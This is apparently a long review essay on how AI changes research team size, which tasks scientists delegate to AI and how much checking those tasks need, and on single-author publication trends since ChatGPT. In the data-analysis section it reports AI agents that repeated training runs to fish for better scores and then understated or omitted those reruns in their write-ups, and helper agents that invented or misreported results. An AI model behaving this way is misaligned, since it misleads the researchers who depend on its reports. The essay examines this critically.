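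Agrawal and colleagues also predict how AI affects team size. In their account of the research process, a team needs enough people to carry out all its tests. Better questions and ideas don't change that number, while better designs or faster testing reduce it. Their main example seems to contradict this. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a design tool, but they cite a 2024 study by Cavalli which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after its introduction, to check and interpret its predictions. The prediction of smaller teams assumes that a team takes on at most one new idea at a time. If better designs lead a laboratory to pursue more ideas at once, it needs more people for testing, which is the growth effect in Fourie's model.

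### Workers, solvers and the size of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023; journal version 2025) presents the theory that Fourie considers closest to his own, but with the opposite sequence. In its model, basic AI makes firms smaller and advanced AI makes them larger. Less knowledgeable "workers" attempt problems, and more knowledgeable "solvers" help workers who get stuck. A research group with doctoral students and a professor is organised in roughly this way.

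Let z be the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and h the fraction of a solver's time that each request for help takes (a different h from the one in the forecasts). One solver can then support

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If each request takes half of the solver's time, the solver can support two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half of their problems. Better workers ask fewer questions, so they allow larger groups.

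Basic AI has about as much knowledge as a worker. It makes routine work cheap and raises the demand for solvers, so the best human workers become solvers. The remaining workers need more help, but the most knowledgeable solvers supervise AI instead of these workers. Advanced AI has as much knowledge as a solver. It takes over helping workers, and the weakest human solvers return to routine work. They are better at it than the previous workers were, so each remaining solver can support more people.

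This contradicts Fourie less directly than it first appears to, because firm size here means output, and the groups under a solver can consist of AI agents. If AI solves 85% of problems unaided and each request for help takes half of a solver's time, one person can supervise about 13 agents. Such a firm may be very large by output but has only one human, and a research group organised this way would write solo papers. Advanced AI could thus produce bigger firms and shorter author lists at the same time.

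Ide and Talamàs find that the effects of AI also depend on whether it can work by itself. AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. AI that can carry out projects alone benefits the most knowledgeable people most, who can direct it. In a research group, students might need less of a professor's time if they can ask an LLM for advice, but the professor might not need the students if an AI agent can do their work. A study that counts both kinds of AI as "use of AI" could mix two opposite changes.

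Neither theory says much about the cost of keeping a large group working together, although Becker and Murphy made this the main limit on team size. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, bring it back by separating competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, or skill at working with others. In their main example, the best size of a firm, counting people and AI agents together, is

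1.75/(1 − k) − 1

where k is the average coordination ability of its members. At k = 0.75, a value they give to most of the humans, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is 16.5, and above 1 there is no limit. Competence does not appear in the formula at all: more skilful agents raise output per head but leave the best size where it was.

In Imas and colleagues' wider model, more competent AI can make firms smaller at first, because one manager can do more with AI agents. Firms can grow much larger only when AI also coordinates well. Imas and colleagues consider today's agents poor at coordination, since groups of them lose information when they pass work on and often fail to divide it sensibly. In Fourie's model, by contrast, a laboratory can grow from three members to eighteen with no additional losses from meetings or misunderstandings. Including such losses would make the predicted growth smaller,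 unless AI reduced them too.

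## Which research tasks scientists hand to AI, and how much checking they need

In Fourie's model, a laboratory that gives a task to AI no longer needs a person for it. In practice, someone usually has to check the result, and that person may be the coauthor whom AI was meant to replace. The number of people a project needs therefore depends on which tasks researchers give to AI and how much they can trust the results.

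### What scientists use AI for

The largest sets of records come from companies that sell the tools. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million research messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. All three work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. The average scientist devoted more than half of their messages to reading and writing. A Chinese summary of the results, Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), puts reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%.

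Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. These figures don't measure errors, because scientists may ask for changes to a correct paragraph, and they send no further message if they fix a mistake by hand or never notice it.

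In a survey of 251 of these scientists, respondents estimated that work of the same quality would take them 1.9 times as long without AI. The figure was 2.83 for research code and 1.35 for administration. The time needed to check and correct output comes first in Zhidongxi's list of the difficulties they named, at 45.4%. The productivity estimates are guesses by people who had applied for free access. OpenAI (2026) chose the first group by lottery from the applicants, which makes them typical of applicants but not of scientists in general. OpenAI also sorted the messages with software and did not read them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand, as Xu (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

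In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) used software to pick out the scientific interactions from 15 million with Google's Gemini models, and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output. Computation had become faster, so physical experiments and validation now held projects up. This fits the acceleration view better than the substitution view, since a biologist who finishes the coding sooner may need more colleagues at the bench, especially in laboratories that also test experiments AI has proposed. But Google, like OpenAI, has a product to sell, and the hours saved are again the scientists' own estimates.

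*AI for Scientific Discovery* (Business Science Daily, 2026) reports that in 207,049 research sessions with Anthropic's Claude models, scientists used AI most for work it already did well and less for the problems they called hardest.

Social scientists use AI mainly to write code. Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences*. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used coding agents, which write and run an analysis by themselves. The share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Generating code was the most common use of AI, reported by 97% of those who used agents and 77% of other AI users. Only a third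 of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

These results may differ from OpenAI's partly because the studies count different things. One request to a coding agent can replace a day of programming, while polishing an abstract may take ten messages, so counting messages overstates writing's share of the work AI does.

In a survey published by Anthropic, people with coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Lyttelton and colleagues warn that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Agents may also help more with starting a paper than with getting it right at the end. Anthropic makes the most popular of these agents and helps fund a study that two of the survey's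 authors run at MIT.

### Literature review

Doctoral students seem most comfortable delegating reading to AI. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, examined the answers of 3,785 students in the sciences and medicine to a 2025 survey by *Nature*. The most common attitude was to accept AI for tracking and summarising the literature but to resist it for writing, data analysis and experimental design. The students chose to take part, and they reported how comfortable they felt with these uses, which may differ from how they actually use AI.

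An AI literature review is hard to judge without knowing the literature. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents two research questions that other researchers had already investigated in unpublished papers, and asked those researchers to assess the results. The agents' reading impressed the researchers, but the finished papers made little use of it. One cited 36 works, compared with 69 in the human paper, and the other cited 16, compared with 52. A reviewer also found that one agent's supposed contribution repeated earlier work.

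A human therefore has to check what the literature review leaves out and whether the results that the AI presents as new really are new. Someone who uses an LLM because they don't know the field is poorly equipped to do either. An expert coauthor can do both in far less time than it would take to read everything from scratch.

### Coding

Agents are much more dependable at programming. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested them on 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The study combined four LLMs with four scaffolds (the software that lets an LLM use tools and run programs). The agents could largely recover the published results, but success varied substantially with the model, the scaffold and the paper.

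Some failures were the agents' own mistakes, and others arose because the paper did not describe its method fully. If it doesn't say how the authors handled missing answers, for example, an agent has to guess, and the program will still run if the guess is wrong.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* uses a benchmark of 221 tasks to test the easier case, in which agents also receive the original code. The benchmark includes studies that can't be reproduced because data are missing, and for these the correct answer is to say so. Both tests involve agents working alone, unlike the AI Replication Games, which compared human teams with and without AI.

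When AI reproduces a published result, scientists can compare its output with the published number, but in new research someone must read the code or try it on data for which they know the answer. Using AI may still save a great deal of work. In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists describe how agents turned their bare-bones program for studying differences in treatment effects into a fully working package. The scientists had designed the method, so they knew what the program should do.

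### Data analysis

Choosing a sensible analysis is harder for agents than running one. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and then treated weak negative results as important findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

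Agents can also make a useless method look good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so repeating a run often enough and keeping the best score will look like progress. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

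The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied behaved more honestly. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code that reproduced every result. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. A scientist who receives only a finished report can't tell whether the agents behaved honestly. The scientist needs the full record of what the agents ran, including anything left out of the report, and has to decide whether the data suit the question.

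Scientists may also be unwise to rely on AI to reject a poor idea. In about 23% of the messages about research ideas in OpenAI's study, scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a question, and in 36% they asked it to improve an idea they already had. The main result of a survey by Bao, Evans and colleagues (2026) is its title, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. A human coauthor, by contrast, has a reason to object to a bad idea, because their name will be on the paper.

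### Drafting and editing

The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote were hard to read, even though the organisers asked for a more accessible version of each. David Africa, one of the original researchers, found the writing so "dense and heavily hedged" that it often hid what the agent had done. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit. One had no figures in its main text, where the human authors had used 15.

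Most researchers ask AI for much less than a full draft, but editing has its own risks. Torres (2026), in issue *No. 024* of a newsletter about AI in science, describes research by Abdulhai and White in which LLM edits meant only to correct grammar changed the meaning of essays. They also found that LLM use increased the number of essays with a neutral answer by nearly 70%. In a scientific paper, a small change in wording could present a correlation as a cause or make a firm result sound weaker, so the author has to check the edited text against both the original and the results. A coauthor's edits need less checking, partly because the coauthor usually knows the results already.

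### Can AI run a whole project?

Kirgis and colleagues designed their study to find out whether an agent that can do every task in a research project can also run the project. They gave agents two questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it is suited to.

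Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing, and internet access. The original researchers then graded the papers as if they were conference submissions.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
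| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran long experiments without help, apart from one software bug that the organisers had to patch. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

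The agents ran into problems when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for did not exist. AI review tools identified many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

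Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to other approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days and repeated almost all the other failures.

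Epoch AI's test had a more objective measure of success. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and no internet access, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. The test compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

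The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Agents that can run any experiment may still have difficulty making a good idea work, even when the idea is in their training data. These results qualify the good marks for engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

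Later tests have had similar results. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, five models fell short of the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning problems for which agents have 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026).

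These scores will probably be out of date soon. In an earlier version of the October test, when an Epoch AI researcher first tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task. This progress is also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They work at METR, whose measurements Fourie used for his forecast.

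AI can already work alone for long periods when a computer can score each attempt. Agents at the AI company Prime Intellect worked on training a small language model as fast as possible, which Kirgis and colleagues list among the tasks where agents have beaten human experts. None of the runs in Prime Intellect's later experiment produced a fundamentally new method, but a faster program is useful even if it relies on familiar ones. AI has gone much further without supervision in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof. Most research has no such automatic check, so someone must decide whether the question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it.

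### Who does the checking

A scientist can check AI's work alone if they know enough about the method. An economist who has run hundreds of regressions will probably spot a bad one. If the project also needs a technique from another field, a specialist may still have to check that part, but for a few hours instead of several weeks. The specialist could then help on many more papers, and author lists might stay the same length while each author did less on each paper. With the Kinect motion sensor, by contrast, many teams could use the measurements without a motion-sensing expert.

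Checking also changes what Fourie's model predicts. Suppose that the main cost of AI is the time people spend instructing and checking it. If research code takes 2.83 times as long without AI, as OpenAI's respondents estimated, then with AI it takes 1/2.83, or about 35%, of the time. Apply that figure to every task in the earlier worked example, where the laboratory begins with 2.8 members and 2.8 units of work. Once AI does everything, the laboratory takes on

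X = 10 × (0.6/0.35)^2.5 = 38.5

units of work. Supervising them requires 0.35 × 38.5, or about 13.5 people. With a fixed budget, the laboratory would keep its 2.8 members and do 2.9 times as much work.

The team does not shrink in either case, but its members now spend their time checking AI's work. The calculation depends on optimistic estimates by keen users, who reported the largest saving for coding. It also assumes that members do the checking. If the leader can do it alone, or if AI becomes reliable enough to need very little, the team gets smaller, as Fourie originally predicted.

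## The share of single-author papers since ChatGPT

If researchers can direct and check AI without a colleague's help, more of them should publish alone. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) looked for this shift in OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, and concluded that the long decline of solo papers stopped or partly reversed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Newer counts from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, also show a recovery, but it began about three years later and is much steeper.

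### Measuring a change of direction

Matsui uses OpenAlex's records from 1990 to 2025, which cover more than 300 million works in 26 fields. The main results come from 126 million journal and conference articles. OpenAlex has no complete record of which papers were peer reviewed, so Matsui treats publication in a journal or at a conference as a sign of peer review. A stricter "core" version keeps only sources on a curated list, and another version covers preprints.

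Matsui tracks the solo share, the percentage of papers with one listed author, because the average number of authors per paper can rise even as solo papers become more common again.

To find out whether the solo share changed direction, Matsui fits one straight line to a field's figures for 2018 to 2021 and another to those for 2022 to 2025, giving more weight to years with more papers. The trend break is the difference between the two slopes:

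Δβ = β(2022–2025) − β(2018–2021)

Each slope, β, is in percentage points per year. Two invented fields show what a positive break can mean:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Solo share, 2018 to 2021 (%) | 30, 28, 26, 24 | 20, 19.5, 19, 18.5 |
| Slope before | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Solo share, 2022 to 2025 (%) | 23, 22.5, 22, 21.5 | 18.5, 19, 19.5, 20 |
| Slope after | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Trend break | +1.5 | +1.0 |

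Field A has the larger break, but its solo share falls every year. Only in field B do solo papers become more common.

### A slower fall in most fields and a rise in eleven

The trend break was positive in 23 of the 26 fields, and in 22 of them it was too large to put down to chance. The solo share rose after 2022 in only 11 fields, but when Matsui placed the break in earlier years, the share rose afterwards in at most three.

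| Field | Trend break (percentage points per year) |
|---|---|
| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business, management and accounting | +1.9 |
| Mathematics, decision sciences, psychology, computer science | about +1.7 each |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

Across all fields, after adjusting for differences between them, the share of peer-reviewed papers with a single author fell by 2.9 percentage points in 2022. It then rose by 0.1 points in 2023 and fell by 0.6 in 2024 and 0.3 in 2025. The decline had almost stopped, but the title *Return of the solo author* overstates the change. The average number of authors per paper also levelled off or began to fall in most fields, though less consistently.

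Matsui thinks the differences between fields depend on how easily a machine can do a coauthor's work. Writing, programming and statistics are important in psychology and computer science, and both fields have large breaks even though their researchers often work in laboratory groups. Chemistry and physics need people to run experiments and instruments, and neither field has a break. This explanation is plausible, but Matsui did not test it formally, and 26 fields are too few for a strong test. Matsui says arts and humanities had little room for a rebound because solo work was already normal there. However, the field's negative break becomes slightly positive (+0.16) when the sample is limited to journals that OpenAlex covered throughout the period, so there may be no continued fall to explain.

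Engineering has the largest break and is the most misleading case. Individual engineers did not become more likely to publish alone, relative to the earlier trend. Counting only the journals and conferences that OpenAlex covered throughout shrinks the break from 2.47 to 0.65. Most of the break therefore seems to come from changes in which authors and journals the database includes. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers, 10 of them solo, and the database then adds a journal with 10 papers, 6 of them solo. The solo share rises from 10% to 14.5% without anyone changing how they work.

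### Researchers who had worked only with others

To separate changes in behaviour from changes in who publishes, Matsui calculated how likely an author who published in a given year was to publish at least one solo paper that year. The calculation holds constant the mix of fields, career lengths, citation counts and lifetime output, so an influx of newcomers, for example, should not affect it.

The probability that a paper has a single author had been falling by roughly 0.9 percentage points a year. In 2022 this yearly trend shifted upward by 0.50 points for peer-reviewed papers, 0.33 for core papers and 0.95 for preprints. Matsui describes the result as a halt or reversal in every version, but "slowdown" seems safer for peer-reviewed papers, because a shift of 0.50 would only reduce the yearly fall from roughly 0.9 points to 0.4.

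The change did not come mainly from habitual solo authors. The break for peer-reviewed papers was larger, at +0.79, among authors with no solo paper in their 14 most recent active years, most of whom had never published alone. It also appeared at every career stage. When preprints were included, the break was largest among authors with five or fewer lifetime publications. Matsui takes this as a sign that LLMs have made it easier to produce a paper without help.

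AI could also raise the probability that an author publishes a solo paper by speeding up all of their work, without replacing any coauthor. An author who writes more papers of every kind is more likely to have at least one solo paper among them. If each paper has a 10% chance of being solo, someone who publishes two papers in a year has a 19% chance of at least one solo paper, and someone who publishes three has a 27% chance. Matsui adjusts for lifetime output but not for the number of papers in that year, so the adjustment doesn't rule this out.

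The break for individual authors also varies in size between fields. It is clear in economics, psychology and computer science but close to zero for mathematicians' preprints and core papers, even though mathematics as a field is near the top of the ranking.

### What the solo papers are about

Matsui also compared the content of 636,454 papers, using software that represents each paper's subject as a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects. Matsui subtracted the change in team papers since 2022 from the change in solo papers to remove shifts that affected the whole of science.

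Solo papers shifted towards computational work, such as simulation and machine learning, and away from work with laboratory equipment. They did not shift detectably towards reviews, theory or large datasets. LLMs help most with computation, so the direction fits the substitution view, but the shift was only 4% of a standard deviation. This part of the analysis covers more than 300,000 papers, so even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

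A typical author's solo papers covered a 23% narrower range of subjects than the coauthored papers of a typical author who published with others. The solo papers were no further in subject from the author's earlier joint work than new coauthored papers were. Matsui infers that researchers are doing alone part of what they used to do with colleagues, rather than leaving collaborations because their interests have changed.

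The closeness to earlier work is evidence against a change of interests. The narrower range is weaker evidence because Matsui measured it only after 2022. Coauthors bring their own interests to a project, so a person's solo papers may always have had a narrower range than their joint ones. To link the narrower range to AI, Matsui would need to show that the gap between solo and joint papers was smaller before ChatGPT.

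### The pandemic, the database and paper mills

Matsui's study has no control group, because ChatGPT became available to researchers in every field at the same time. Anything else that changed around 2022 could have caused the break, and Matsui does not claim to have proved that AI caused it.

Differences between fields count against the pandemic as an explanation for the recovery in the share of single-author papers. Large teams published heavily on COVID-19, which would have lowered the share for a while, and it might simply have recovered afterwards. If so, the fields where the share fell most during the pandemic should have recovered most, with medicine and immunology in the lead. Instead, chemistry and the arts and humanities fell sharply and did not recover, while mathematics and decision sciences recovered without having fallen. In engineering, the rebound was about twice the fall.

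This makes a simple recovery unlikely, but the pandemic could still have affected the result. The line for 2018 to 2021 includes two pandemic years, and anything that made it steeper also made the later break look larger. Matsui calls the test suggestive, partly because the period used to measure the pandemic's effect runs to 2023 and so includes the first year after ChatGPT's release.

Changes in OpenAlex are a more serious problem. At the end of 2021 it lost Microsoft Academic Graph, an older database it had relied on, and in July 2023 it revised the software that decides which papers belong to which author. In a separate count of OpenAlex articles, Alsudais (2026), *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the solo share fell from 30.0% in 2020 to 25.5% in 2021 and 22.5% in 2022. Solo articles fell by 22% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, while team articles fell by only 2% and 5%.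 Researchers are unlikely to have given up working alone so suddenly, just before ChatGPT was released.

Applying Matsui's formula to these figures, without the weights, gives a slope of −2.3 before 2022 and almost zero afterwards. If the pre-2022 line ends in 2020 instead of 2021, its slope is only −1.3, so including 2021, a doubtful year, increases the change in slope by a full point. Matsui uses a different selection of papers, so the size of this effect may differ, but that series also fell fastest just before the change in slope.

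Matsui's best check uses only the 45,621 journals and other sources that published in every year from 2018 to 2024, which account for about three quarters of peer-reviewed papers. Excluding sources that had entered or left the database cut the break by more than half, from +1.72 to +0.75 points a year (95% interval 0.41 to 1.10). In the remaining sources, the share of single-author papers had been falling by 1.18 points a year and then fell by 0.42 points a year. The decline slowed by nearly two thirds but did not turn into a rise. This check cannot detect changes in how OpenAlex recorded authors within the same journal.

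Researchers wrote most of the journal articles that appeared in early 2023 before they had ChatGPT. Matsui uses November 2022 as a common reference date but accepts that publication delays blur it. Leaving out the months from November 2022 to June 2023 gives a break of +1.38, but the interval then runs from −0.03 to 2.79, which just includes zero.

Some of the extra solo papers may also be worthless. Paper mills, which sell fake or very poor papers, can now use an LLM to write them. The rebound was largest among preprints, which anyone can post with little scrutiny. It also appeared in peer-reviewed and core sources, so junk preprints cannot explain all of it, but Matsui filtered papers by type of source, which doesn't show how well they were refereed. Matsui adds that a mill that needs fewer people because it uses an LLM is itself a case of substitution, though this is hardly evidence that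 AI can replace a good coauthor.

### A later and steeper rise on arXiv

The arXiv records avoid several of these problems. Papers appear there within days of submission, and the list of authors rarely changes afterwards. Of the solo papers that Alsudais found in the April 2022 records, 99.88% still had one author four years later.

On arXiv the solo share fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. It rose slightly to 11.2% in 2025, and then much faster:

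| Quarter | Solo share in 2025 | Solo share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| April to June | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| July to September | 11.1% | 17.0% |

The latest figure is close to the yearly levels of 2017 and 2018. The share rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject areas between early 2025 and early 2026. Alsudais calculates that nearly all of the increase came from rises within these areas rather than from growth in subjects with many solo authors.

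These figures also show that the trend break can easily mislead. Matsui's formula, again without the weights, gives arXiv a positive break of about 0.5 points in 2022, although arXiv's solo share kept falling for two more years. Matsui reads the large rebound among preprints as a sign that AI's effects appear first where publication is quickest. That argument looks doubtful, because arXiv is one of the largest preprint servers and its solo share did not start rising until 2025.

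Contaldi (2026) dated the change more precisely by tracking four groups of arXiv papers month by month, excluding any also listed under computer science.

| Field | Solo share, January 2022 to November 2025 | Solo share, September 2026 | Change in solo papers, 2025 to 2026 | Change in team papers, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | +70% | +33% |
| Condensed matter physics | 7.6% | 11.8% | +71% | +13% |
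| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | +44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | +28% | +6% |

The last two columns cover January to September of each year. In the first three fields, the solo share turned upwards between September and December 2025. In the last quarter of that year, AI companies released several models that could work through long tasks on their own, including writing and running the analysis. Contaldi found no such turn when ChatGPT came out. Fourie's null result for author counts through 2025 also fits this later date.

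Contaldi uses experimental particle physics as a control because the growth in its submissions did not change abruptly in 2025 or 2026. The field's share of single-author papers did not rise either. This is consistent with the link to AI, since papers in this field report measurements by large collaborations, not work that one person can finish at a desk. But it is odd that almost a quarter of them had a single author. Alsudais notes that arXiv sometimes lists a whole collaboration, such as ATLAS, as one author. If that is common in particle physics, the single-author share is a poor measure of how often people in the field work alone.

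The dates do not match perfectly either. The best estimate is that the solo share in mathematics began to rise in September 2025 (the uncertainty runs from July to November), before most of the new models appeared. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about 1% of mathematics preprints disclosed substantial use of AI, beyond polishing, in March 2026, compared with 14% in the first 20 days of August. By March, the solo share had already been rising for months. Authors may have used AI without saying so, but disclosed use alone cannot account for the early part of the rise.

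The new solo papers have mostly added to team papers rather than replaced them. arXiv received about 3,100 more solo papers and about 9,600 more team papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In mathematics, where submissions roughly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to a larger number of authors, 18% to more papers per author and only 15% to smaller teams. Many of the new solo papers may therefore exist only because of AI, in which case it did not replace a coauthor. The exception is quantitative biology, where team papers fell while solo papers rose, but Contaldi did not investigate why.

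Contaldi's own paper shows how one person can now complete a project of this kind with AI, and why a solo byline no longer means that the author did all the work. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, with some 60 interventions from Contaldi, who estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Such speed also makes it easy to flood arXiv. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors now risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked LLM output, such as invented references. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The growth in mathematics papers does not seem to come from a few prolific people. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month. When Contaldi drew samples the same size as the previous year's total,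 the figure was 10.8%, compared with 7.8% a year earlier. These figures do not measure the papers' quality.

The limit may distort later counts. Only teams can spread their papers among several submitters, so solo papers could decline after October 2026 even if just as many researchers want to write them.

### Why small teams are shrinking in the Nature Index

On 23 July 2026, nine days after the date on Matsui's paper, *Nature* published a report titled *Could small-team science be dying out?* It found that papers with one or two authors were declining fast in the Nature Index, a database of articles from leading journals. This seems to contradict Matsui's result, but the two counts differ in at least four ways.

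The Nature Index and Matsui's data differ first in coverage. Panels of working scientists choose the index's journals by naming those in which they would most like to publish, according to Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions*. An older version of the list had 145 journals, while Matsui's peer-reviewed data include tens of thousands of sources. The more selective core version of Matsui's data has a break of +0.70, about 40% of the +1.72 in the full peer-reviewed data. A list of elite journals is more selective still, so it would probably show a smaller rebound or none.

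The choice of fields works in the same direction. The index began with the natural sciences and later added health. Two of its main subjects, chemistry and physics, are the ones where Matsui found no break in the trend of the solo share. Business and psychology, which have some of the largest breaks, are mostly or partly outside the index's coverage. Medical papers have unusually many authors, so adding medical journals would also reduce the share of small teams even if no researcher changed their habits.

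The choice of years to compare can produce a steep fall by itself. In Matsui's peer-reviewed data, the share of single-author papers dropped by 7.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2022 and by another 0.8 by 2025. Comparing only 2018 with 2025 would show a fall of 8 points and hide the slowdown, even though nine tenths of the fall happened before researchers could have published much with ChatGPT's help.

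Finally, counting papers with one and two authors together misses the most direct kind of substitution. If AI replaces one member of a pair, a two-author paper becomes a solo paper and the combined total stays the same. The total can even fall while solo papers recover, if two-author papers decline by more than solo papers increase.

Together, these differences are large enough to explain why the two counts point in opposite directions. In Matsui's own check on continuously indexed journals, a much broader group than those in the Nature Index, the solo share was still falling by 0.42 points a year, so a continuing decline in the Nature Index would be expected. Only a year-by-year count of solo papers in an unchanged list of the index's journals could show whether the decline has slowed there too.

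### Growing author lists and gift authorship

For the acceleration view, Matsui cites *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) as a source for the idea that LLMs increase the number of coauthors and encourage gift authorship. Cunningham and colleagues analysed 17 million Semantic Scholar papers from 2000 to 2024. Author lists grew in all 23 fields, and the average in computer science rose from 2.6 to 4.6 authors. Solo papers became less common.

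Cunningham and colleagues suspect that a growing number of listed authors contribute little or nothing, a practice known as gift authorship. Their evidence is each person's output when the credit for a paper is divided equally among its authors. By this measure, someone who appears on four papers in a year, each with four authors, has an output of one paper. If people put in the same total effort as before, this figure should stay about level as teams grow. Instead it fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020 and by more than 20% over the last five years.

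Larger teams also spend more time on coordination, and papers may require more work than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues assume that email, shared software and other tools have offset the extra effort, but they do not measure this. The steep fall in recent years is even less reliable, because Semantic Scholar is missing many recent papers, which makes authors look less productive than they are.

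The study documents the long rise of team science well, but it does not attribute longer author lists to LLMs. Most of the increase in length came before LLMs existed, and the part of the study about AI concerns exaggerated language and readability. Its yearly data also end in 2024, too early to include the change in trend on arXiv.

### Authors who write with AI and authors who don't

A better test of the two views compares researchers who use AI with similar researchers who don't. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) made this comparison in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, using 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They classed researchers as AI-assisted writers if words typical of LLMs became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022, and matched them with other researchers who had similar earlier careers.

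By 2025, the AI-assisted writers were publishing 72% more papers than the comparison group, relative to 2022. They had 36% more solo papers and 17% more distinct coauthors in a year. The two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT. This comparison supports a link between AI and solo work more directly than Matsui's trend break does, although researchers who adopt AI may be more ambitious or have more projects close to completion.

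More solo papers need not mean less teamwork. If AI-assisted writers' total output is 1.72 times as high and their solo output 1.36 times as high, the solo share of their papers is about a fifth lower than it would otherwise be (1.36/1.72 = 0.79). This calculation is rough because the estimates come from models with different controls, but these writers seem to have expanded their joint work even more than their solo work. Their number of distinct coauthors rose much less than their number of papers, so they may have written more often with the same people, in smaller teams, or both.

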